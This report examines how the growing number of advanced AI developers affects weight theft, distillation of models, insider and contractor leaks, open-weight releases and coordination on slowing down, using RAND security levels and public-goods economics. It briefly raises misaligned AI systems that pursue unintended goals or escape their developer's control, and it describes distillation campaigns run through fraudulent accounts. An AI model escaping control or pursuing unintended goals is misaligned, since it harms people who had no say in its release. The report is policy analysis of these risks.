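# Information security and coordination when many organisations build advanced AI

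## What a larger number of developers changes

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and several dozen other organisations also train models. Each decides how tightly to guard its models, how long to test them and how soon to start on the next one. Much of the effect of these decisions falls on other people. Thieves who copy a company's model can use it against anyone, and a system that escapes its developer's control can do harm far from the company that made it. A company that slows down for safety may also lose customers to a rival.

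The number of organisations building advanced AI is itself a safety question. Some proposals would merge the leading Western efforts into a single project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough research note, gives as its best guess that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because of the power a single project would hold. The researchers stress that they are very unsure, and that no one should be confident that a merger would do more good than harm.

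### Basic terms

Here, a developer is an organisation that trains its own advanced AI models, whether it is a company, a state project or a laboratory. This is narrower than common usage. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts any organisation that designs, builds or adapts AI models or systems, which includes a firm that builds a shopping assistant on someone else's model. There are many such firms. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets* (André, Bétin and colleagues, 2025) recorded more than 12,000 AI tools for consumers. The narrower definition excludes firms that only rent access to a model, because they have no model that could be stolen and don't decide how the model is trained.

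Training a model means showing it examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies the files has the model without having paid to train it, though they still need suitable computers to run it. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Algorithmic insights, another kind of secret, are unpublished knowledge of how to train a model better or more cheaply. A person can take an insight out of an organisation just by remembering it, but only someone with the means to train a model can use it.

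The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given time, and by extension the developers that build them. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining frontier model*, calls it a moving label, which lawmakers have tried to pin down by setting thresholds for the computation used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. The European Union sets its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set theirs at 10^26. Fixed thresholds quickly become outdated. OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 exceeds the European threshold, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP according to the research institute Epoch AI, although newer models overtook it long ago.

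A misaligned system is an AI system that pursues goals its developer did not intend. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can happen. The training objective may be an imperfect stand-in for what the developer wants, or the model may learn a goal that fits all its training examples and then carry it over wrongly to new situations. Their definition is wider and also covers conflict with the intentions of users or society. Under the narrower definition, a system that faithfully serves a malicious developer is not misaligned, though it is dangerous for another reason.

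### How many developers there are

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, a 2026 policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), counts 9 developers of language models for cognitive tasks such as reasoning and coding in January 2024, and 47 by April 2026. The number of active text models grew faster, from 22 to 453.

The figure counts developers whose models are sold by cloud providers. According to the method note in the OECD's *AIKoD data*, the researchers collect cloud providers' public price lists and record which firm developed each model on sale. Some of the rise may therefore reflect cloud providers selling more developers' models, rather than new organisations training them. The method leaves out models that are undisclosed or run only on a customer's own machines, and the OECD warns that it may under-represent countries such as China, where access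 is restricted. It would also miss a secret state project, or a company such as Safe Superintelligence, which Newcomer's *The AI 100* cites as a laboratory without public products. The count has no minimum size, so a firm with one modest model on one cloud counts as much as OpenAI.

The figure of 453 models warrants even more caution, because much of that growth could be new versions of old models. The OECD treats a model as new if it differs in any of six technical respects, including the date of its last update and the amount of text it can take in at once.

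Far fewer developers compete at the top. The OECD finds that the number at what it calls the AI Economic Frontier has grown from 2 to 8 in three years, but a model reaches that frontier by offering the best performance at its price, so a cheap and middling model can qualify. Computing capacity is a closer measure of the frontier in the ordinary sense. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much capacity five of the top frontier developers were using in December 2025, in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. (SpaceXAI is the former xAI, which merged with Elon Musk's rocket company in February 2026, according to myMotherLode's *AI companies are barreling toward huge Wall Street debuts*.) The margins of error are wide, and those for OpenAI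 and Google DeepMind overlap.

All five belong to American companies. NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* cites a count by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in which ten leading Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, launched 16 models in September 2026 alone.

Counting developers by training compute gives a middle figure. By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. Judging by their names, these came from twelve developers, including Mistral in France and Aramco in Saudi Arabia. DeepSeek is not among the twelve, although André and colleagues place its R1 model of January 2025 at the very top of AI capabilities, at a fraction of the usual development cost. A count based on compute alone can therefore miss a highly capable developer that others did not expect.

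### Leakage, misaligned systems and coordination

With more developers, weights and insights may leak more easily, somebody may be more likely to build a misaligned system, and developers may find it harder to hold back together. All three involve what economists call an externality, a harm or benefit of one party's choice that falls on others.

Suppose an extra round of tests would cost a developer $100 million and lower the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. The tests would be worth $1 billion to society, ten times their price. But if the developer would bear only 5% of the damage, through lawsuits and lost business, the tests would be worth only $50 million to it, so it would skip them. The developer need not be reckless or miscalculate to make this choice, because it counts only the costs it would bear itself.

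A developer whose model weights are stolen loses some of its commercial lead. The rest of the harm falls on whomever the thief attacks and on other developers, whose lead over the thief also shrinks. Where several developers hold the same insight, the most careful of them gains little from its precautions, because a thief can steal the insight from the least careful. Forethought argues that more projects mean more security systems that can fail, and perhaps more models to guard. It also gives reasons to doubt that more projects are less secure. Some of what an attacker can exploit grows with the number of staff and buildings, however many organisations they belong to, and a single project would be a more tempting target, which might draw heavier and earlier attacks. Some spillovers are also beneficial. The OECD credits open-source development with lower entry costs, pressure on prices and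 more transparency.

The number of developers at the frontier matters most for weight theft, because capable attackers want frontier weights. More developers matter for the theft of insights, because those behind the frontier hold many of the same insights and could also use stolen ones. They can also gain some of a rival model's abilities without breaking in, by training on its outputs (distillation).

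The externality is clearest with misaligned systems. The developer collects the profits of an early release, but if the system turns out to pursue goals of its own, people who had no say in the release share the damage. This risk depends on how many developers can build a system that could do serious harm. At any one moment these may be only the few at the frontier. But the level at which a system becomes dangerous does not rise just because the frontier has advanced, so other developers reach it later. In Epoch AI's data, the first model above 10^26 FLOP appeared in February 2025, and Epoch projects that if trends hold there will be about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. These figures count models, and one developer may release a dozen. Still, it seems likely that the number of organisations above any fixed threshold will grow, even if there are never more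 than five developers at the frontier.

In coordination, the spillover is a benefit rather than a cost. A developer that slows its capability work so that safety work can keep up bears the loss of revenue and competitive position alone, while everyone shares in the added safety. Each developer therefore has a reason to let the others do the slowing. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on the industry to slow its improvement of models, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his essay. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* sets this beside the product calendar of early October, when Anthropic released a cheaper model, OpenAI began to roll out a new ChatGPT interface and Google announced a workplace agent. These products are weak evidence of bad faith, because a cheaper model and a new interface do not advance the frontier, and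 the companies had presumably done most of the work before the essay appeared.

Those who did not endorse it are the harder problem. According to NDTV, President Trump has told the American developers that they cannot risk slowing down, and his main concern is China. Coordination therefore has to include every developer close enough to overtake the others during a pause, which is more than five and probably well under 47. In 2025 André and colleagues saw five or six developers taking turns at their price-and-performance frontier, with around ten following closely, so about fifteen is a fair guess at the number that would have to agree.

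### The chance of at least one failure

A short formula captures the intuition that more developers mean more risk. Let p be the chance that any one developer fails over some stated period, where failing means, say, that it builds a misaligned system. The chance that this developer does not fail is 1 − p. If there are N developers and their fortunes are independent, the chance that none of them fails is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one failure is whatever remains:

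1 − (1 − p)^N

If p is 5%, the combined probability is 14% for three developers and 40% for ten. The 5% is illustrative and isn't anyone's estimate. The table also includes a lower value of p and the numbers of developers given above.

| Number of developers (N) | Where the number comes from | p = 1% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a single project | 1% | 5% |
| 3 | illustration | 3% | 14% |
| 5 | frontier developers in the Epoch AI data | 5% | 23% |
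| 10 | illustration | 10% | 40% |
| 12 | developers above 10^25 FLOP, from the Epoch AI list | 11% | 46% |
| 47 | language-model developers, from the OECD brief | 38% | 91% |

The bottom row is mostly a warning against counting the wrong developers. Many of the 47 could not build a dangerous system if they tried, so giving them all the same 5% makes the total misleadingly high. The first few additional developers also raise the total more than later ones do. At 5% each, the third adds 4.5 percentage points, the tenth 3.2 and the forty-seventh less than half a point.

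The same arithmetic roughly applies to the other two effects. If N developers hold the same secret, the formula gives the chance that at least one of them loses it. If ten developers promise to hold back and each has a 95% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all ten do so is about 60%.

The formula rests on three weak assumptions. The first is that developers fail independently. They use similar methods and buy from the same suppliers, so one flaw may affect several at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. If developers always fail together, the chance of at least one failure stays at 5% however many there are. If no two ever fail together, the chances for ten developers add up to 50%. Without independence, the answer for ten developers could be anywhere between 5% and 50%. A low figure in that range isn't wholly good news, because it means that when one developer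 fails, the others tend to fail too.

The formula also treats developers as equally careful. If nine of the ten have a 1% chance of failure and the tenth has 41%, the average is still 5%, but the chance of at least one failure rises from 40% to 46%. Nearly all of that risk comes from the tenth developer, and without it the chance would be under 9%. In a case like this, who the developers are matters far more than how many there are, and removing three of the careful ones would only lower the chance from 46% to 44%.

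The last assumption, that p stays the same whatever N is, may be the weakest. Rivals may make a developer hurry, and economists have built models in which p depends on N for that reason. Forethought points out that rivalry can also lower p, because competitors scrutinise one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products to the extent that customers want them and can tell the difference. Which effect is larger is an open question. Under the formula, if competition raised p from 5% to 8%, the total risk from ten developers would rise from 40% to 57%. For ten developers together to be no riskier than one developer at 5%, each would have to cut its own chance of failure to about 0.5%.

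## How models and technical knowledge leave a developer

Others can obtain a developer's model itself, its knowledge of how to train one, or only the abilities that show in a model's answers. Some routes leave much more evidence than others. Distillation requests pass through the developer's own servers, where it can count them, and publication happens in the open. A successful theft by an intelligence service may never become public, so the best-documented routes aren't necessarily the most damaging.

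### Theft of weights

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the research organisation RAND, is the usual reference on guarding weights. It concentrates on them because a thief who has the weights avoids nearly all the expense of developing a model. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million on training GPT-4, and Google nearly $200 million on Gemini Ultra. The thief still needs computers to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost under half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). The thief also needs the architecture (the layout of the network), which an expert may be able to infer from the weights. Once the thief can run the model, the developer can't monitor how people use the copy, refuse a request or withdraw access.

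The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so an attempt to copy them out is easier to notice or block than the theft of a short document. Few employees need to read the whole file, and a developer can let most of them use the model through software that doesn't give them access to the weights.

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, from password guessing to bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one doesn't make up for weak protection against another, so RAND grades a developer's defences as a whole, by the most capable attacker they would probably stop.

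| Level | Attack it should probably stop | Typical attackers | Examples of what the level requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | amateur attempts | hobbyists, untargeted mass attacks | standard commercial security products |
| SL2 | opportunistic, moderate-effort attacks by professionals | individual professional hackers, capable groups on a low-priority job | guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
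| SL3 | attacks by crime syndicates and insiders | well-known criminal groups, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | few people with access, and only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | standard operations by leading state hackers | services able to run more than 100 such operations a year | isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
| SL5 | top-priority operations by the most capable states | the handful of operations those states care about most | a storage network with no outside connection, eight independent layers of security |

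No level guarantees security. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a developer at that level. The upper levels also involve a good deal of guesswork. The 32 experts RAND interviewed largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a first attempt to write down the requirements for SL5, followed in 2026.

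The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic are at SL3 or just below it, citing two unnamed people. Reuters could not verify that rating, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said that neither fully meets SL3 (Free Press Journal, 2026).

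Anthropic's own risk report of August 2026 is probably better evidence than the anonymous grade. In it, the company conceded that its security was not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against government-backed hackers using advanced techniques. Anthropic had little to gain from this admission, though its further claim that no leading developer had reached the necessary level serves its interests more. The picture is similar in *Security*, an undated talk hosted by the research group FAR.AI, where the speaker guessed that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, and stressed that nobody says this publicly.

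If these grades are right, a capable state that made frontier weights a priority could probably steal them. In *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, Gupta reports that Rosen's remedies include cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access. Rosen also expects such steps to slow the improvement of models. A developer that took them would therefore slow its own progress for protection that largely benefits other people, which is a reason to expect developers to do too little.

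Very few leaks of weights are publicly known. RAND counted one case by 2024, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports about Meta and the French developer Mistral, and neither leak involved a break-in by hackers. This is only weak evidence that weights are safe. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public, and most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. An intelligence service might also use a stolen model quietly without revealing the theft, while a criminal who sold one would probably reveal it.

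### Distillation

In distillation, a rival sends a developer's model a large number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This requires no break-in. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but they object when others distil those models against their terms.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributes over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and just over 150,000, or about 1%, to DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the developers went through resellers that spread requests over many accounts. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

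Most of the requests involved coding, using software tools and step-by-step reasoning. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which gives the rival's model examples of how to reach an answer as well as the answer itself. Others asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria. A developer can use these grades as the reward in reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and learns from the score.

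A competitor can start collecting a new model's answers very soon after its release. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Training on the answers takes longer, and Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training.

Anthropic says it traced each campaign to a specific developer with high confidence, partly from internet addresses and account data. Outsiders cannot check its logs, but other companies have reported similar activity. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* reports that OpenAI complained about DeepSeek in a letter to a committee of Congress on 12 February 2026, and that Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model. The White House made a similar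 accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued a joint advisory that names six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say the six have extracted billions of tokens from American models through millions of requests since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. Z.AI, for example, had drawn on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 by mid-2026 (Help Net Security, *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*). The advisory may not be fully independent evidence, since the agencies presumably got some of their data from the companies that had complained.

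A distilled model learns only from the original's answers to the questions a rival thought to ask. The rival doesn't get the original's weights, its training data or the engineering that made it efficient to train. It still needs a capable model of its own to start from and chips to train it on, and to keep up it has to distill again whenever the original improves. Anthropic thinks distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, which is plausible because answers to coding questions contain few examples of a model refusing to help with a weapon.

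#### How much of the rivals' progress it explains

The agencies, as quoted by CyberScoop, call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Anthropic makes the weaker claim that the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Anthropic also has a stake in the answer because it supports American controls on chip exports to China. If Chinese progress comes from copying, that progress isn't evidence that the controls have failed.

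Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, which supports those controls, argues that it is unknown how much of the ability of Kimi K3, Moonshot's model of July 2026, comes from distillation and how much from its developers' ingenuity. It also reports leaked remarks in which Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, said that a shortage of chips was holding China back. He wanted 200,000 Huawei 950 chips to train a frontier model, and Huawei could supply 16,000. If distillation could replace training on that scale, the shortage would matter much less to him.

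How much 150,000 exchanges could add to a model depends on the stage of training. They are negligible next to the trillions of tokens that a model reads in the first stage. But DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model describes a later stage that used only about 800,000 examples, and 150,000 good ones would be a substantial addition to that. Distillation therefore probably explains more of the reasoning and coding skill that developers add late in training than of the underlying model.

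Cost estimates have the same problem. DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on training its V3 model, and the agencies object that this omits the value of the data DeepSeek got by distillation. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in a RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, that DeepSeek itself also excluded earlier research and experiments from the figure, and they cite an estimate of well over $500 million for its total hardware spending.

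Fortune (2026) describes a dispute over where distillation stops being standard industry practice and becomes theft. Computer Weekly notes that the American developers face accusations about their own training data, and that Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over more than seven million pirated books. These accusations weaken the developers' moral complaint against distillation, but they don't change how much ability it transfers from one developer to another.

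A developer cannot completely prevent people from using a model's answers to copy it, because it sells those answers. The agencies recommend checking customers' identities, watching for accounts that run day and night, and giving suspected copiers less informative answers. They also mention adding random noise to a model's outputs, which makes copying harder but can also make the answers less accurate for honest customers.

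### People, suppliers and accidents

Algorithmic insights leave mainly through people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who rated obtaining insights through people as highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. Insights exist in code, documents, messages and memory, and a valuable one can be very small. The experts said that the idea behind the transformer, the network design that modern language models are based on, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A training system's code, which can run to tens of thousands of lines, is harder to take.

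Stolen weights give the recipient one finished model, which newer models will overtake. A technical insight can improve every model the recipient trains afterwards, but a recipient without chips, data and engineers can do little with it except sell it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research on language models from 2012 to 2023 which found that better methods halved the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer that obtained a year of a leader's insights would need about a third as much computation for the same result.

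Some secrets may be useful even to a recipient who can't train a model. In December 2026 the NSA warned that unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, according to Daily Sabah. A spy service that learned a new way of breaking codes might be able to use it directly.

#### Changes of job and trade-secret cases

Insights usually spread when people change jobs. Engineers may lawfully take their general skill and experience to a rival, but not documents or specific trade secrets. That limit is hard to enforce when the secret is an idea, so the cases that reach court tend to involve files.

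In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had uploaded more than two thousand pages about Google's AI data centres to a private account while secretly working with two technology companies in China. The uploads began in 2022, and Google didn't discover them until late 2023. The pages covered chips and supporting software, which is useful knowledge for a company that wants to build its own training centre.

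xAI's lawsuits show how much harder it is to prove that a rival benefited. In August 2025 the company sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had accepted a job at OpenAI, for allegedly taking confidential files. A month later it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get at xAI's secrets. In February 2026 a judge dismissed the complaint against OpenAI because xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct, but allowed xAI to amend it. An employee may well take files without the new employer requesting or using them.

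Foreign states also try to place their own people inside developers. In the filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic says that people have sought jobs there under false identities, and warns that state-backed actors or competitors could pressure staff after they join (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs*, drawing on Financial Times reporting). Anthropic describes the false applications as something that has already happened, though companies have legal reasons to list every conceivable risk in such a filing.

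Developers protect their knowledge partly by controlling who can enter parts of their offices. OpenAI has divided its offices with turnstiles and screened areas, and at Meta even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the Superintelligence Lab's building. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues regard this kind of separation as the main principle for protecting insights, because fewer people then know the whole of any secret. It also makes research harder. They expect a developer to need isolated facilities, intensive vetting and limits on travel and remote work to defend against the most capable states. These restrictions would probably hurt daily work more than protecting weights does, since insights come up wherever researchers talk to one another.

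#### Contractors and early users

Developers pay outside firms to have people rate and correct their models' answers. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, about 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models for this work between May 2025 and April 2026, and outside vendors were responsible for vetting them.

In April 2026 Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The flaw had been open for several weeks, with Mythos Preview exposed for about two of them, and Anthropic closed it the day it found out. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data, but a rival's agent with the same access could have used the model for distillation. It is also concerning that Anthropic did not discover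 the misuse itself.

A supplier may work for several developers at once. Its staff see which skills each client is trying to teach its model and what kind of examples the client buys. They can pass an idea from one client to another without copying a file, and perhaps without realising it was secret.

The two leaks of weights that RAND mentions also began with trusted outsiders. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week somebody had posted the files online for anyone to download. In January 2024 a Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had chosen to share the files, so better defences around its own computers would not have helped.

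### Deliberate publication

Developers and their researchers also give knowledge away. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, and rivals built their own language models on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of another published method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. A rival that had stolen this method before publication could have improved every later model it trained. Publication gave the same benefit to everyone who could train a model, including developers that would never have stolen the method.

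A product can also reveal an unpublished idea. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and which outsiders could easily notice and reverse-engineer. OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 about four months later. If the American agencies are right, distillation helped DeepSeek develop R1, but seeing that the approach worked presumably helped too.

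Publishing a model's weights transfers the most. Everyone gets them at the same time, and the developer cannot take them back. In 2025 Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, reported that Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, hosted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models with the safeguards deliberately removed. OpenAI had delayed its open-weight model gpt-oss for extra safety tests, but hundreds of versions without the safeguards appeared after its release. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without comparable evaluations. Özcan and colleagues also see benefits in open weights, which give start-ups, teachers and governments tools they would otherwise lack and let independent researchers examine a model directly.

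How much capability becomes public this way depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months in October 2025. Özcan and colleagues put the performance gap that year at about 15%. Both figures are averages over many tests, and a model can be close on one skill and well behind on another. In 2026 Anthropic tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons work. They typically performed between its mid-range Sonnet models and its much stronger Mythos class, so they were behind the frontier but often still capable enough to cause concern.

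When one developer distils another's closed model and publishes the weights of the result, some of the closed model's abilities become available to people who could not have stolen it or run a distillation campaign themselves. Several of the companies named by the agencies publish their weights. Part of a developer's work may therefore become public even if it publishes nothing itself, probably with weaker safeguards.

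### Comparison with other industries

The economist Edwin Mansfield studied the same question in manufacturing, surveying 100 American firms in 13 industries for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and had detailed information about how it worked within about a year of its development. The information leaked by much the same routes as in AI. Employees changed jobs, engineers talked, suppliers and customers passed it on, and rivals read patents and took products apart.

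Information seems to spread faster in AI. *Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns* (Curry, 2026) describes how reports of Anthropic's Mythos model came out through leaked documents in March 2026, when only early customers had access to it. The three-month lag for open-weight models is also much shorter than Mansfield's year, even though it measures when rivals had a working model of similar ability, which is more demanding than having the information, as Mansfield measured.

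The comparison is imperfect. Mansfield relied on firms' own estimates, and a firm may not notice everything that its rivals find out. The lag between AI models reflects more than leakage, because developers also make discoveries independently and read the same papers. Stopping every leak would lengthen the lag, but nobody knows by how much. Mansfield's manufacturers also had nothing like model weights. A rival that obtained a new machine still had to build a factory to make more of them, while a copied model works as well as the original and costs almost nothing to copy again.

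The faster a secret leaks, the less it is worth. Suppose that a developer keeps all its new insights to itself until they leak, that its rivals discover nothing on their own in the meantime, and that better methods keep halving the required computation every eight months. With Mansfield's delay of a year, the developer could get nearly three times as much out of the same chips as its rivals. With a delay of three months, it could get only about 30% more, which is less than OpenAI's lead of about 40% over Anthropic in computing capacity at the end of 2025.

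## How leakage grows with the number of developers

When several developers hold the same unpublished insight, whether it stays secret depends largely on the least careful of them. Economists call this a weakest-link problem.

Adding developers can raise the risk of a leak even when their secrets differ. Each developer has its own model weights, but a thief who wants a capable model may find the third-best nearly as useful as the best. If one developer is a year ahead, its rivals have no equivalent model to steal, so the risk depends on that developer's own security. The problem is therefore worst when many developers have similarly capable models.

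### Weakest-link, total-effort and best-shot goods

Keeping a shared secret is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they contributed to it. People tend to contribute too little to public goods because they hope that others will contribute instead. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, showed that the size of this shortfall depends on how individual contributions combine.

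Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to illustrate three ways that individual efforts can determine security. If a wall's strength depends on the sum of all the builders' work, security is a total-effort good. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, only the smallest contribution counts, and security is a weakest-link good. If a city has several walls and the highest is enough to keep attackers out, security is a best-shot good.

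Information security involves three kinds of public good. Guarding a shared secret is close to a weakest-link good, because the secret's safety depends mostly on the least secure developer that holds it. Warnings about attackers are additive, since each developer sees different attacks. A better defence is a best-shot good, because everyone can use it once one developer has invented and published it.

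Hirshleifer found that the shortfall tends to be much milder for weakest-link goods than for total-effort goods, and worse for best-shot goods. A party that slacks on a weakest-link good lowers the result for itself too, and nobody else can make up the difference. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the same order in experiments with people, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*.

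The participants in those experiments moved in turn, which makes the results less encouraging for shared secrets, because developers mostly can't see how well their rivals guard them. Varian shows that when everyone chooses at once, a weakest-link good has many stable outcomes, including one in which nobody makes any effort, because no one gains by doing more than the least careful party. When each party can see what the previous one did, they reach the best of these outcomes.

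The number of parties matters mainly because they differ. In Varian's model, a weakest-link system is only as reliable as its least careful party, so adding identical parties doesn't change its reliability. If the parties' costs differ, a larger group is more likely to include one for which care is very expensive, and that party determines the reliability of the whole system. Suppose developers' care is spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 100. A developer picked at random would score 50 on average, while the least careful of three would average 25 and the least careful of nine would average 10.

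A pure weakest-link rule is too simple, because careful developers can also lose secrets. Shared secrets better fit the mixed cases Hirshleifer later described, in which every contribution counts but the smallest counts most. If four developers each have a 2% chance of losing a secret and a fifth has a 30% chance, the chance that at least one loses it is 35%. Halving the fifth developer's risk would lower that total by 14 percentage points, while halving the risk at one of the other four would lower it by less than one point.

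### Why a developer buys less protection when its rivals are careless

*Interdependent Security* (Kunreuther and Heal, 2003) examines how careless neighbours affect a party's willingness to pay for protection, starting with airlines deciding whether to screen luggage. An airline that screens its own passengers' bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in a bag transferred from an airline that doesn't. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 started in Malta and changed planes in Frankfurt and London, where neither airport inspected it.

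In a version of their model for secrets, N developers all hold the same secret, and each decides whether to buy protection. An unprotected developer has a chance p of losing the secret through a breach of its own, and protection eliminates that risk. The secret may also leak through each unprotected rival with chance q. If it leaks by any route, the developer suffers a loss L, and further leaks of the same secret do no more damage.

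Protection saves a developer money only if the secret would otherwise have leaked from that developer and from nobody else. The expected loss from its own breach is pL. The chance that none of its N − 1 unprotected rivals leaks the secret is (1 − q)^(N−1). Protection is therefore worth buying only if it costs less than

pL(1 − q)^(N−1)

Suppose that p and q are both 0.2 and L is $500 million, which makes pL $100 million. These are invented figures.

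| Unprotected rivals | Chance that at least one of them leaks the secret | Most that a developer would pay for protection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | $100 million |
| 1 | 20% | $80 million |
| 2 | 36% | $64 million |
| 3 | 49% | $51 million |
| 4 | 59% | $41 million |
| 9 | 87% | $13 million |

As the number of unprotected rivals grows, the amount worth spending on protection approaches zero. This result comes from Kunreuther and Heal's model of computer networks, and it doesn't hold for airlines. A bomb can explode only once, so the more airlines there are, the less likely it is to end up on any particular one. If four careless neighbours each have a 20% chance of passing on a threat (q = 0.2), an airline that screens its own bags has a 19% chance of being harmed by someone else's. For a protected computer on a network the figure is 59%, because one virus can infect every machine. A leaked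 secret resembles the virus, since one leak hurts everyone who was relying on the secret.

#### Two stable outcomes

Suppose that protection costs $60 million and there are five developers. If the other four are protected, the fifth will pay for protection too, because it otherwise expects to lose $100 million. If none of the other four is protected, the fifth won't pay, because protection is then worth only $41 million to it. Both situations are stable, but each developer spends $60 million when everyone buys protection and expects to lose $336 million when nobody does.

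Persuading some developers can be enough to move all of them from the bad outcome to the good one. In this example, once two of the five are protected, each of the other three has only two unprotected rivals, so protection is worth $64 million to it and it has reason to follow. Economists call this tipping. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) gives conditions for tipping when the parties differ, as developers do.

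A fine can have the same effect. Kunreuther and Heal calculate the smallest fine that would make protection worthwhile for a party even if none of its rivals had it. In the example, that fine is just over $19 million. Once everyone has protection, nobody gains by dropping it, as Wharton Magazine's *At Risk* notes about sprinklers in a block of flats.

The problem is harder if protection costs more than $100 million. At $150 million, no developer would buy it even if all the others had, although all five would be better off if each paid than if each lost $336 million. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and two developers volunteering to buy protection would not lead the others to follow. The upper security levels may well cost more than $100 million, given how much they would slow research.

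Making developers pay for the harm their leaks do to others would help in principle, but Kunreuther and Heal doubt that it works well in practice, because tracing the cause of a loss is slow and expensive. Investigators of the Lockerbie bombing needed months of forensic work to identify the bag that had carried the bomb. A stolen model would probably be easier to trace to its developer, but a leaked insight that five developers share might have come from any of them.

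#### How well the model fits AI

The model is too pessimistic because it assumes that a second leak does no harm. A criminal group and a foreign state would do different things with the same secret, so a developer's protection keeps some value after a rival has leaked that secret.

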